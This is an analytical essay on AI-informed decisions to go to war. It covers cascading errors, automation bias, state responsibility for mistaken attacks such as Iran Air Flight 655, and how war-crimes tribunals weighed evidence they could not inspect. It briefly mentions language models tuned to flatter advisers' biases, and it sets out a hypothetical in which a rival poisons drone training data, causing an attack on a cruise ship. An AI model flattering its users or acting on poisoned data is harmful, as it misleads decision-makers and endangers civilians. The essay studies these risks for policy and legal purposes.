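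*Interactive and nonlinear complexity* comes from the links between components. An error in one component can spread to others and cause harm far from where it began. In the imagined system, the planning models learned how the adversary's forces move from civilian data gathered in peacetime. When the adversary prepares for war, its forces behave in ways that the data did not cover. The models might then predict the wrong location, and the leader might order an attack with little chance of success. Also, because the planning models start from the threat analysis, a false alarm reaches the leader both as a warning and as the premise of a detailed plan, which the leader may mistake for confirmation.

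*Software complexity* comes from models that learn and whose outputs are hard to predict or trace. Assaad and Williams note that a machine's purpose and capabilities limit how far it can surprise its users. Even so, a leader who sees the threat level jump may be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault, an exercise or a real attack. People may then trust the system too much or too little. The article's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American depth charges exploded around a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. The naval officer Vasily Arkhipov did not take the explosions for the start of a war, but someone who accepted an adviser's interpretation without question might have fired. Training can match people's trust to a machine's reliability only if trainers can reproduce the situations the machine will face, which Assaad and Williams consider unlikely for decisions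 to go to war.

*Dynamic complexity* comes from speed and scale. Data arrive from many places with different delays, so the system may combine events from different times. For example, it might show this morning's troop movements alongside yesterday's ultimatum but omit last night's offer to negotiate, because the transcript has not yet been translated. Training data also go out of date, so a model trained on one government's behaviour may be wrong about the next one.

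Better explanations would mainly help with software complexity, by showing the leader why the threat level had jumped. They would help less with a plan built on a false alarm, since each model's explanation of its own step could be accurate. They would not reveal the offer to negotiate, because no model had received the transcript. The system is imaginary, so the article shows ways such a system could fail, but not how often it would.

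### The arithmetic of ten steps

Suppose a decision passes through ten steps, from collecting an image to briefing the leader. Each step is right 99% of the time, and an error at any step makes the decision wrong. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. Almost one decision in ten would be wrong, even though the office responsible for each step could truthfully report 99% accuracy.

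Errors are independent when an error at one step does not make an error at another more or less likely. In a headquarters they often aren't independent, because offices share data and know what their colleagues have already checked. The table uses invented figures to show how much this can matter.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| Each step has its own independent 1% chance of error | 90% |
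| Every step reads one database and fails only when it is wrong, 1% of the time | 99% |
| A machine takes over one step and is right 99.9% of the time, but people relax at the other nine and fall to 97% | 76% |

Sharing a database improves the figure, because all the errors fall on the same few decisions. But it does harm when some of the steps are supposed to be checks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and three reviewers each catch 90% of the errors that reach them. If the reviewers miss errors independently, each wrong target has a one in 1,000 chance of passing all three, so probably none will. Now suppose five of the ten errors come from a database that all three reviewers rely on. Those five will get through however careful the reviewers are, and the expected number of wrong targets that pass review rises from 0.01 to about 5.

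A more accurate machine can make the whole decision process less accurate if the people using it become less careful. Experiments on automation bias suggest that some loss of care is likely, though a headquarters would have to measure how much. Testing the machine by itself would show its improved accuracy but not the change in how people work.

A useful check therefore draws on separate evidence. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because a simulation had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. Connecting every database would be only a partial remedy. A link could have carried the analyst's correction about the school in Minab to the people choosing targets, but it could carry a false entry just as easily.

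### The people who connect the parts

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses the term *integrators* for the people who fit AI into an organisation's existing procedures, equipment and chain of command. They include project managers, lawyers, security specialists and experts on how people use machines. They decide, for example, which database each step reads and what appears on a reviewer's screen, and hardly anyone notices them when they do their job well. Integrators must understand both the developers who build the model and the users who act on its output, two groups that may know little about each other's work.

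In March 2025, senior American officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal. They accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, and nobody hacked the app. Müller and colleagues argue that trained integrators would have noticed the danger of using ordinary phones with no way to verify who owned a number.

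Integrators' early choices also limit later ones, which is called *path dependence*. Suppose a government adopts a commercial language model to summarise intelligence. Its integrators can adjust the model with extra training but cannot rebuild it, and some of its biases will be hard to remove. Staff then design forms, courses and record systems around the summaries. If someone later finds that the model exaggerates threats, replacing it will mean redoing much of that work, so the government may keep the model and attach a warning to its summaries.

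Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that models trained on past data carry old assumptions into new plans. As a state relies on these models more, it may become less able to examine its own conduct and reform itself.

Integrators may lack the power to prevent any of this. Some are temporary contractors, and a minister who dislikes their safeguards can overrule them, dismiss them or switch to the public version of the model. They also have few opportunities to test a system meant for a handful of leaders. An earlier version of the article, *Integrators at War* (2025), adds that when something goes wrong, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators. But if Central Command staff wrongly believed that Maven would flag old data, correcting that belief was the kind of work integrators are supposed to do.

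### Advisers who consult the same machine

*Groupthink* is the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Leaders can guard against it by seeking advice from several ministries and agencies, but this works only if the advisers reach their views independently. Suppose the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service all ask the same language model to summarise the same reports. Their representatives arrive at the meeting in agreement, and the leader mistakes one analysis for three. Nobody has pressed anyone to conform, so the usual signs of groupthink are missing.

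Müller and colleagues point out that language models can also strengthen each adviser's confirmation bias, because developers tune them to give convincing and agreeable answers. An adviser who asks for evidence of an enemy's hostile intentions may receive a persuasive list and never ask for evidence that the enemy is afraid or confused.

Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy in Tokyo, recommends in Erskine's collection that governments create a *challenge function*, meaning people whose job is to question AI-supported analysis. He says they should do this routinely in normal times so that it is already a habit when a crisis begins. Britain adopted a similar idea, though not for AI, after an official inquiry criticised the government's case for invading Iraq. *The Good Operation*, a 2018 defence ministry handbook, says that all staff can challenge a plan and recommends bringing in outsiders.

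Challenging an assessment does not guarantee a better one. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B contested the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power. The agency revised its estimates, but many of Team B's own claims later proved exaggerated. Its members were independent of the agency but not impartial, because they had started with a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions.

AI might also help reduce groupthink. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who study trust between states, suggest in the same collection that it could help leaders recognise when an adversary is acting out of fear, perhaps in response to the leaders' own actions. A model could be instructed to argue against the majority, which human advisers may avoid doing to protect their careers. The model's objections would still be useless if the leader's staff removed them from the briefing.

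### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Researchers who study hazardous technology have long disagreed about how much safeguards can achieve. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. In an interactively complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one event follows another with too little slack for people to step in.

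Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought it was shut because an indicator light had gone out. The light accurately showed that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve, but it did not show whether the valve had closed. Relying on the light made the accident worse, because operators then reduced the emergency flow of cooling water and part of the reactor core melted.

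Extra safeguards do not necessarily solve the problem, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. Perrow also argued that unexpected interactions require people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. They studied *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work every day with few serious accidents. On a carrier, authority shifts to the people with the relevant knowledge when operations speed up, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, and officers reward people who report their own mistakes. When one sailor reported losing a tool on deck, aircraft had to divert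 ashore, and the sailor received a public commendation.

These methods should transfer more easily to targeting than to decisions to start a war. A carrier crew sees the result of each landing at once. A targeting headquarters also makes many decisions, and could learn from them if it investigated enough strikes. Governments seldom decide to go to war, and each case usually involves a new enemy. Müller and colleagues add that nobody can know what would have happened if the government had decided differently, so an unnecessary pre-emptive attack might never be recognisable as a mistake.

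In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against American experience with nuclear weapons. He thought that Perrow's theory explained it better, even though no incident had led to an accidental nuclear war. He found many close calls, including some that safety measures had helped to cause, and organisations with reasons to hide their failures.

One way to loosen the coupling is to keep some slack in decisions about force. Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, argues in Erskine's collection that governments should do this because highly optimised procedures break when conditions change. A government might, for example, require a delay between an AI-generated warning and any pre-emptive attack. But Osoba describes a hypothetical state whose slow AI governance delays its decisions so much that its threat to respond deters enemies less.

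### Duties to design, monitor and repair

If an outcome depends on how the parts of a decision process interact, explaining one part cannot fully account for it. Someone must also answer for the design of the whole process, including which steps share data. Others must monitor whether accuracy changes as people adapt to the software, and make sure that corrections reach every office that needs them. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) likewise argues that oversight should cover a system's entire life cycle.

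Assaad and Williams reject the defence that "the machine is at fault", because software operates within a larger system of people, procedures and equipment. They favour examining every stage from design to use to find the failure. Yet they write that if the false Soviet missile warning of 1983 had led to an attack, liability would ultimately have rested with whoever made the final decision. This view gives too little weight to the people responsible for a warning system that misidentified sunlight as missiles.

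The proposed remedies divide these duties among several people. Müller and colleagues offer integrators ten "pillars", a checklist that begins with whether to use the system and ends with how to respond if it fails. In a later article, Osoba proposes a minimal governance standard to encourage a culture of accountability. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, recommend officers responsible for AI and incident records modelled on those that armed forces keep for other mishaps.

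| Remedy | Proposed by | Practical experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert safety reviews, repeated after specified changes | Assaad and Williams | Safety engineering in other fields |
| An independent regulator | Assaad and Williams | Regulation of nuclear and other hazardous technologies |
| The ten pillars, with training and better documentation | Müller and colleagues | Use of a general version in industry and teaching; an invented case for war |
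| A minimal governance standard | Osoba | Private companies' practice |
| AI officers and incident records | Probasco and colleagues | Military mishap reporting |
| A challenge function | Heng | Earlier challenges to intelligence, with mixed results |

This experience makes the remedies plausible, but none of it comes from a trial in an AI-informed decision to go to war. Governments could run such trials as exercises. Renic suggests using virtual reality to speed up a simulated decision and find the point at which people can no longer intervene effectively. Organisers could also plant a false entry in a shared database and compare how often teams with and without a challenge function find it.

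### What investigators can still trace

Describing military decision making as a complex system can shield the individuals involved from blame, just as blaming an institution can. But even when nobody could have predicted how the system's many parts would interact, investigators with good records can often work out afterwards how they did.

On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and helicopters were using different radio frequencies, and the helicopters were transmitting the wrong identification code for the area. The crew of a radar plane failed to warn the fighter pilots, who mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and scholar, blamed *practical drift*, his term for how each unit's habits had gradually moved away from the written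 procedures meant to coordinate the units.

No single error was enough to cause the deaths. Investigators still established which codes the aircraft used, who was monitoring the radar and who fired, but deciding how much blame each choice deserved was harder. A court-martial tried only one officer, from the radar plane, and acquitted him.

An inquiry into an AI-informed decision could ask who made every reviewer depend on the same database, and whether that person knew the reviewers had no other source. Those questions would have answers even if nobody could have foreseen the particular false entry that caused the harm.

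## Mistaken AI-informed decisions to go to war and the responsibility of states

Investigators reconstructed how American jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, but no court convicted anyone. If the helicopters had belonged to another country, that country would not have needed a conviction to seek redress, because a state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. It is less clear whether an attack made by mistake is unlawful. AI that warns of attacks, or responds to them by itself, could make mistaken attacks more common.

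### When a state may strike first

The UN Charter's exception for self-defence applies "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, held that an armed attack is a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects. The United States takes the broader view that any unlawful use of force counts.

Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that a state's right to respond to an attack depends on timing. A state may fight off an attack that is under way. Once the attack is over, force may still be lawful to prevent another, but a late response that only punishes is an unlawful reprisal. Before an attack begins, many lawyers would allow force if the attack is imminent, while others read the Charter literally and would not. Roscini finds no legal basis for using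 force against an attack that is merely possible.

Lawyers who accept the use of force against imminent attacks disagree about what "imminent" means. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Deeks and colleagues describe a looser test, under which a state may act in its last feasible window of opportunity. Suppose a hostile state will hide its missiles on Friday and plans to fire them some months later. Thursday might be the last chance to destroy them, but on Webster's test the missile attack would not yet be imminent.

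Force must also be necessary, meaning that no peaceful measure would reasonably protect the state. The state need not try negotiations or sanctions first if it can reasonably expect them to fail. Force must also be proportionate. Unlike the targeting rule of the same name, this requirement applies to the whole response, and most scholars judge it by whether the response goes further than defence requires. In 2005, the ICJ found that Uganda had acted disproportionately by seizing towns and airports hundreds of kilometres inside Congo in response to cross-border raids. The right of self-defence is suspended if the UN Security Council takes effective measures to restore peace.

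Before striking first, a government therefore needs good grounds for believing that an attack is imminent, that it has identified the attacker, that peaceful measures would fail and that the force it plans to use is no more than it needs. A warning model mainly provides evidence about whether an attack is imminent.

### What a forecast can prove

An American special forces unit reportedly built a model, Raven Sentry, that predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with 70% accuracy. Insurgents attacked often, so the model had many examples to learn from. Attacks by one state on another are much rarer, and their circumstances vary so much that past cases may be a poor guide to future ones.

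Because planned attacks are rare, alarms are also less reliable than a model's accuracy suggests. Suppose a model detects 90% of planned attacks and raises a false alarm in 10% of crises in which nobody plans to attack. If attacks are planned in 20 of 1,000 crises, the model detects 18 of them and raises 98 false alarms in the other 980. Only about one alarm in six is real, although the model is right in 90% of crises.

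A government might want to act on such an alarm anyway to reduce expected deaths, but the law of self-defence does not permit force for that reason alone. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and a first strike would kill 5,000. If the alarm has a 16% chance of being real, waiting would lead to about 16,000 expected deaths, so a simple comparison favours the strike. But a government that reasoned this way would, in about five cases out of six, attack a country that was not about to attack it.

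Roscini, drawing on Deeks and colleagues, argues that a system that reports a 90% likelihood of attack should at least show what that estimate is based on. A leader who learned that the forecast depended on troop movements could ask whether a planned exercise explained them. The ICJ has called the necessity test "strict and objective", with no room for discretion, so a government could not meet it simply by showing that it trusted its software.

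Some commentators argue that better prediction should loosen the legal limits on force. If AI showed that a foreign leader would inevitably start a war, they say, another state could save lives by removing that leader early. Roscini replies that a forecast gives only a probability, and that earlier warning leaves more time for peaceful measures. The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if the forecast were perfect.

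### What makes a state responsible

The rules on state responsibility come mainly from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

An AI-informed use of force is usually easy to attribute to a state. As Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) explains, armed forces are organs of the state, so hostilities that they conduct with the help of AI are the state's own conduct. This holds even if an officer exceeds orders. The state also answers for its armed forces' decision to use AI software, even if a contractor wrote it.

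A state could therefore be responsible and owe compensation even if the developer of a model and the officer who relied on it were both blameless. In its discussion of the targeting rules, *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. The difficulty is that the legal effect of mistakes is unclear, as it was before AI.

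A state has a defence if it can show that it acted in lawful self-defence. It can also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance materially impossible. This second defence fails if the state helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. If no defence succeeds, the state must stop the wrongful conduct and repair the harm by restoring what it took or destroyed, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. It may owe compensation for material losses even if a defence succeeds.

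### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the military also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, 290 people died.

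The ship used Aegis, a system that combined radar, tracking and weapons control. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reviewing officers concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft; that was the crew's job. An operator called the plane an F-14 after receiving a military identification signal. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because his equipment was still set to the area around the airfield. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

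The plane was climbing, but a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the plane, and less than five minutes after he learned of the possible threat. Navy medical staff suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a stressed person who is convinced of a threat rejects evidence that does not fit.

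Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the plane was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its real altitude. Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had started the sea battle and let an airliner fly into it. The Pentagon cleared the captain and withdrew a mild censure of the air defence officer.

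People had labelled the plane an "F-14", so an explanation of how Aegis tracked it would not have justified the label. An explanation of the evidence might have helped, by showing that the label rested on a signal that never reappeared, but Rogers would have had only moments to read it. The large screen that he and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended finding a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. A one-word indication of this would probably have been more useful than a full account of the software.

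The ship's recordings were more useful afterwards. The Pentagon first said that the plane was diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation found it was climbing inside the corridor. Without the recordings, investigators would have had only the memories of a crew who sincerely remembered a descent.

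Iran sued the United States at the ICJ, arguing that the attack was deliberate and that even a mistaken identification would have been grossly negligent and no less unlawful. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction. President Ronald Reagan had already offered the families *ex gratia* payments, which a government makes without accepting a legal duty to pay. The U.S. Department of Justice recorded his reason as humanitarian.

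Iran and the United States settled in February 1996, and the court removed the case from its list, according to the ICJ's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996). Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* puts the payment at $131.8 million for several disputes, including $61.8 million for the victims' heirs. The United States did not admit liability, and the court did not rule on whether a mistake of this kind is lawful.

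### Whether an honest mistake excuses a state

The Charter does not specify what happens when a state wrongly believes that it is under attack. The table shows how three possible standards would apply to Flight 655.

| Standard | When a mistaken attacker is responsible | Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever there was no attack to justify the force | Responsible |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | When the mistake was insincere or unreasonable | Disputed |
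| Honest mistake | When the state did not really believe it was under attack | Not responsible if the crew were sincere |

The Charter's wording lends support to strict liability, since an attack either occurred or did not. But after the *Vincennes* incident, the United States suggested that a mistake of fact might not make it legally responsible, and Britain, France, Italy, Japan and several other states seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts an honest and reasonable mistake as a defence, but only for on-the-spot reactions in emergencies as urgent as Webster described. This defence would more easily cover a captain with a minute to decide than a cabinet that had discussed a computer's forecast for a week.

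*The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021), a commentary on Iran's 2020 shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner, concludes that state practice is inconsistent and that any customary defence of mistake is at best "emerging".

Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a state can breach the ban on force without intent or negligence. Buchan's main historical example is the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, caused by outdated maps. China called it a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Buchan admits that China did not specifically cite the ban on force, so the example is suggestive but not conclusive.

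Buchan would hold a state responsible only for effects that a reasonable state would have foreseen, to keep responsibility from becoming unlimited. This test is stricter than asking whether the state took reasonable care. Suppose tests show that a defensive system wrongly attacks one in 1,000 ships it meets, and engineers know no way to improve it. A state that sends it where it will meet 2,000 ships can expect two mistaken attacks. Under Buchan's test, the state is responsible for them even if it did everything reasonable to prevent them. A defender of the reasonable-care standard could reply that deploying such a system is itself unreasonable.

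Buchan's argument that the ban applies regardless of intent also leaves open whether a reasonable mistake should count as self-defence. The crew of the *Vincennes* intended to use force, but they mistakenly believed they were under attack.

If the standard is reasonableness, it also matters whose belief a court examines. Rogers may have acted reasonably on what he was told, but his own ship had the aircraft's correct altitude. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in a case about British soldiers who shot three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire to prevent a bombing, but held Britain responsible for how it had planned and controlled the operation. The case concerned human rights, not war between states, but the same approach would prevent a government from avoiding responsibility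 on the ground that its leader sincerely trusted badly tested software.

### Three scenarios with autonomous defences

Three invented scenarios from legal scholarship show how these standards might apply to AI. Each involves armed underwater drones that can respond to an attack without waiting for an order.

In the first case, State A tests its drones in the usual way and deploys them to fire at anything that threatens it. Two warships from State B pass peacefully through A's coastal waters, as the law of the sea allows. The drones malfunction, mistake the ships for attackers and sink them.

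Under strict liability, A has broken the ban on force. Under a standard of reasonableness, it might not have, if it can prove it built and tested the drones with proper care. The same would apply if people had ordered the attack on the advice of a decision-support system. The most serious objection to the reasonableness standard is that B lost two ships and their crews despite doing nothing wrong, so A, which chose to delegate the decision to a machine, should bear the loss. Requiring A to compensate B even without finding a breach would partly answer this objection, although lawyers disagree about whether A would owe compensation.

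A's developers may not be able to find out why the drones fired. Test records could still show that A had been careful, but an explanation of the error would help a court decide whether better tests would have caught it. An unexplained failure should count against A if A has the burden of proof, and the failure would also be a good reason to withdraw the whole fleet.

In the second scenario, State B secretly corrupts the data State A uses to train its drones. The drones mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire at both the ship and a naval centre in State C's territory.

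State A is probably responsible if State B corrupted the data before A tested the drones and reasonable security or testing would have revealed the corruption. If B hacked well-protected drones after the tests, A can more plausibly argue that it acted reasonably, and it might plead force majeure. B may be responsible for the force used against State C if B could foresee that the drones would fire on others, and B arguably broke the law of war by enabling an indiscriminate attack on civilians.

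Everyone now knows that enemies try to corrupt AI systems, so a state like A that deploys one has arguably assumed the risk. Buchan would excuse A only if the interference was not reasonably foreseeable, for example because it was unprecedented or highly sophisticated. This gives A an incentive to exaggerate how sophisticated any successful hack was. A court would need the system's security records to judge that claim.

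In the third scenario, A's drones approach B's drones just outside A's coastal waters and use sonar to study them. B's drones jam the sonar. A's drones treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's drones respond by sinking A's drones. Each side has designed its drones to defend themselves, but neither has tested them against another autonomous system.

The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force, so A may have acted lawfully until its drones were sunk. But jamming is not very threatening, and answering it with shots may have been unreasonable. B could argue that shots in international waters justified self-defence, although no human life was at risk. Both states seem to have acted unreasonably, because they should have foreseen this kind of escalation. In 2015, when these drones were rarer, such an encounter might have counted as force majeure and excused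 both states.

A state might object that it cannot test its drones against a rival's secret system. It could still test them against an ally's drones or a simulated enemy, and make them slower to fire at machines whose behaviour they cannot interpret. Finding that both sides acted unreasonably also does not settle who owes what for the sunken drones.

### How much care a state should take

A standard of reasonable care would cover the whole life of a system. The state would need good training data, realistic tests, protection against hackers and a legal review of any weapon. One proposal adds three requirements for systems that could start a war: very high confidence in their performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into them, and trials against another autonomous system. If states do not think reasonable care already includes these requirements, they could adopt a stricter standard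 of "abundance of caution".

The proposal is sensible, because a mistaken war is far worse than the burden of extra testing, but it doesn't define "very high" numerically. If a system correctly recognises threats 99.9% of the time and examines 10,000 contacts a year, it will make about ten mistakes a year. A useful standard would limit the expected number of mistaken attacks over the whole deployment, as well as the error rate per decision.

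Governments must also take care when using a system that only advises them. Roscini suggests that AI could raise the standard of diligence, because a state must judge the need for force on all the information reasonably available. If the *Vincennes* crew could have used software to learn that the plane was climbing, failing to consult it would have been harder to excuse. A government that bought a warning system could not then plead ignorance of evidence in the system because nobody had read it.

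### Courts and the Security Council

States have rarely had to defend such mistakes in court. The ICJ can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, whether for that dispute, in a treaty or through a general declaration. Vidmar, writing about defences to the ban on force, considers the lack of a compulsory court to hear individual excuses a serious problem.

Even a state that gets a judgment may wait years for it and receive no compensation. In 2003 the ICJ held that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 were not lawful self-defence, partly because the United States had not shown that the platforms were military targets. But Iran had sued under a commercial treaty, and the court awarded it nothing because the attacks had not breached the treaty's protection of trade between the two countries.

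The Security Council can act faster, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can veto a resolution against itself. Seventeen days after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the Council unanimously expressed deep distress and regret but did not condemn the United States.

A state that suffers a mistaken attack may have only hours to decide whether to retaliate. In the scenario of the corrupted drones, State C could lawfully strike back only if it still needed to use force to defend itself. State A would have to persuade C quickly that the attack was a mistake and that the drones would not fire again. A could shut them down and share their logs, though this might reveal to a rival how A's defences work.

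## How the Yugoslavia tribunal judged evidence it could not inspect

A state that shares its logs after a mistaken attack still has to persuade others to believe them, and few of them will understand the software. Judges face a similar problem whenever a case depends on specialist evidence. In *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war*, Logan (2026) argues that the judges' experience offers a way to account for AI-informed decisions even if the AI remains opaque.

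Logan's main example is the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court that operated from 1993 to 2017. Its judges relied on DNA matches and American satellite images, although they were not scientists and could not check for themselves how either was produced.

### The assumption behind demands for transparency

In Logan's view, much of the demand for explainable AI rests on this reasoning:

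1. People can hold a decision-maker accountable only if they are certain what happened in the decision process.
2. They can be certain only if the process is transparent, meaning that they can get accurate information about it.
3. The workings of many AI systems are not transparent.
4. Nobody can therefore be held accountable for a decision that relied on such a system.

Logan rejects the second step and relaxes the first. A court is never absolutely certain about the past or what went on in a defendant's mind. It needs enough certainty for a verdict, and gets it by weighing evidence.

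Logan thinks transparency and accountability seem naturally linked because of how democracies keep records. The Truman presidential library, for example, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima, mostly officials' memoranda. Historians and citizens can use them to work out who advised what. An AI system leaves no comparable account of its reasoning that people can read.

This contrast is overstated. Memoranda do not record everything that influenced President Truman either. Software can record what it received and displayed more completely than any minute-taker, but it leaves no readable account of the steps in between. Logan's argument is therefore most convincing as a claim that accountability does not require transparency about a model's internal workings. The tribunal's cases do not show that a court could judge a decision without information about the rest of the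 decision-making process.

### Survivors, graves and photographs in the Krstić case

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the UN had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. In its judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, the ICTY (2001) drew on testimony from men who had been taken prisoner on 13 July and held in a meadow and on a football field, and from people who had passed by on buses. Aerial photographs confirmed that masses of people were there that day.

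The judges also heard from men who survived the executions by pretending to be dead, and from a soldier who took part in one of the largest. Investigators had exhumed 21 gravesites, and the judges found that the forensic evidence "strongly corroborates" important parts of the survivors' testimony.

Corroboration works because independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a field contains a mass grave. If a survivor describes a grave there, and such an account is ten times as likely when the grave exists as when it doesn't, the chance rises to about 71%. If an aerial image of disturbed earth is also ten times as likely when there is a grave, the chance rises to about 96%. But if the image analyst has heard the survivor's story and would report disturbed earth in any field, the image adds almost no evidence.

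The tribunal's sources were not completely separate. In a trial transcript published by the ICTY, a prosecutor explained that other evidence sometimes led the chief investigator to a site, and he then requested images of it, while a few times the images came first. In either order, the later evidence can test the earlier, as long as it could have contradicted it. For example, an image of untouched ground would have counted against a witness who described a grave there.

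The images were also valuable because the perpetrators could not alter them. Bosnian Serb forces had dug up bodies and moved them to other graves. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Aerial and Satellite Images*, a guide to how international courts treat such evidence, the judges in Krstić's case used aerial images and soil traces to establish this.

The evidence of systematic killing from the graves was much stronger proof that the crime had occurred than of what General Krstić intended. In 2001 the tribunal convicted him of genocide, its first such conviction, and sentenced him to 46 years in prison (ICTY, *Radislav Krstic becomes the First Person to be Convicted of Genocide*, 2001). Logan writes that the forensic evidence helped the judges establish his genocidal intent. But IWPR reports that in 2004 the appeals judges changed the conviction to aiding and abetting genocide, which requires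 knowing of others' intent without necessarily sharing it.

### The challenge to DNA matching in the Popović case

The number of dead mattered legally because genocide requires intent to destroy at least a substantial part of a group. The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) identified victims by comparing DNA from the graves with samples from relatives of the missing. Its forensic director, Thomas Parsons, testified at a later trial that an identification required a 99.95% match, according to Detektor's *More than 6767 Srebrenica Residents Identified* (2013).

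If that figure is the chance that an identification is right, about three or four of 6,767 identifications would be wrong even if all of them only just met the standard. At the error rate Israeli officers reported for Lavender, about 677 would be wrong. Judges can understand and compare figures like these without being able to do the laboratory work.

In the case of Vujadin Popović and six other accused, the defence called experts who attacked both the ICMP's methods and the credentials of the people using them. According to Logan, the judges concluded that the defence's analysis "serves only to strengthen the conclusion" that the DNA results were reliable. ICTY transcripts show how detailed the questioning was. In one, a defence lawyer on his second day of questioning a forensic expert asks what the ICMP counts as a match. In another, Parsons returns to court more than a year after he first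 testified so that the defence can cross-examine him again.

A failed challenge strengthens evidence only if the challenger had a fair chance of finding a fault. An expert can expose a contaminated sample by checking the raw data and the laboratory's procedures, but can do little more than express doubt if given only the final list of names. Defence lawyers also had a strong reason to look for mistakes, which an armed force's own reviewers may lack.

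Judges also decide whose challenges they will hear. In the later trial of Zdravko Tolimir, they refused to admit a defence expert's report on population movements around Srebrenica. SENSE, a news service that covered the tribunal, reports that the majority cited the report's flawed methods, the author's lack of qualifications and his personal concern with the case. One judge dissented because he thought the author's experience as a senior officer qualified him. The majority may have been right, but a similar dispute over AI could easily exclude outsiders, since the people with the most experience of a military system work for the company that built it or the force that uses it.

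Even undisputed DNA evidence had limits. Detektor reports that Parsons agreed it could not show when or how a person had died. The tribunal needed other evidence to establish that the people in the graves had been executed.

### The secret origin of the satellite images

Tolimir, the Bosnian Serb army's chief of intelligence and security, received a life sentence, according to the ICTY's *Zdravko Tolimir sentenced to life imprisonment for Srebrenica and Žepa crimes* (2012). The United States had provided images on condition that nobody discuss its sources and methods in court. Tolimir objected that nobody could verify the images.

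Logan describes the images as *self-authenticating* documents, meaning the judges accepted their origin because of who had supplied them. The defence then had to show that the images were unreliable, without knowing how the Americans had made them.

The Leiden Guidelines attach less importance to trust in the supplier. The judges lacked evidence about how the images originated, how anyone had edited them, and whether the prosecution had received them in their original form. But expert reports identified the places and people shown, investigators testified about how they had used the images, and forensic findings supported them. On this account, much of the images' credibility came from corroboration, whereas Logan credits authentication.

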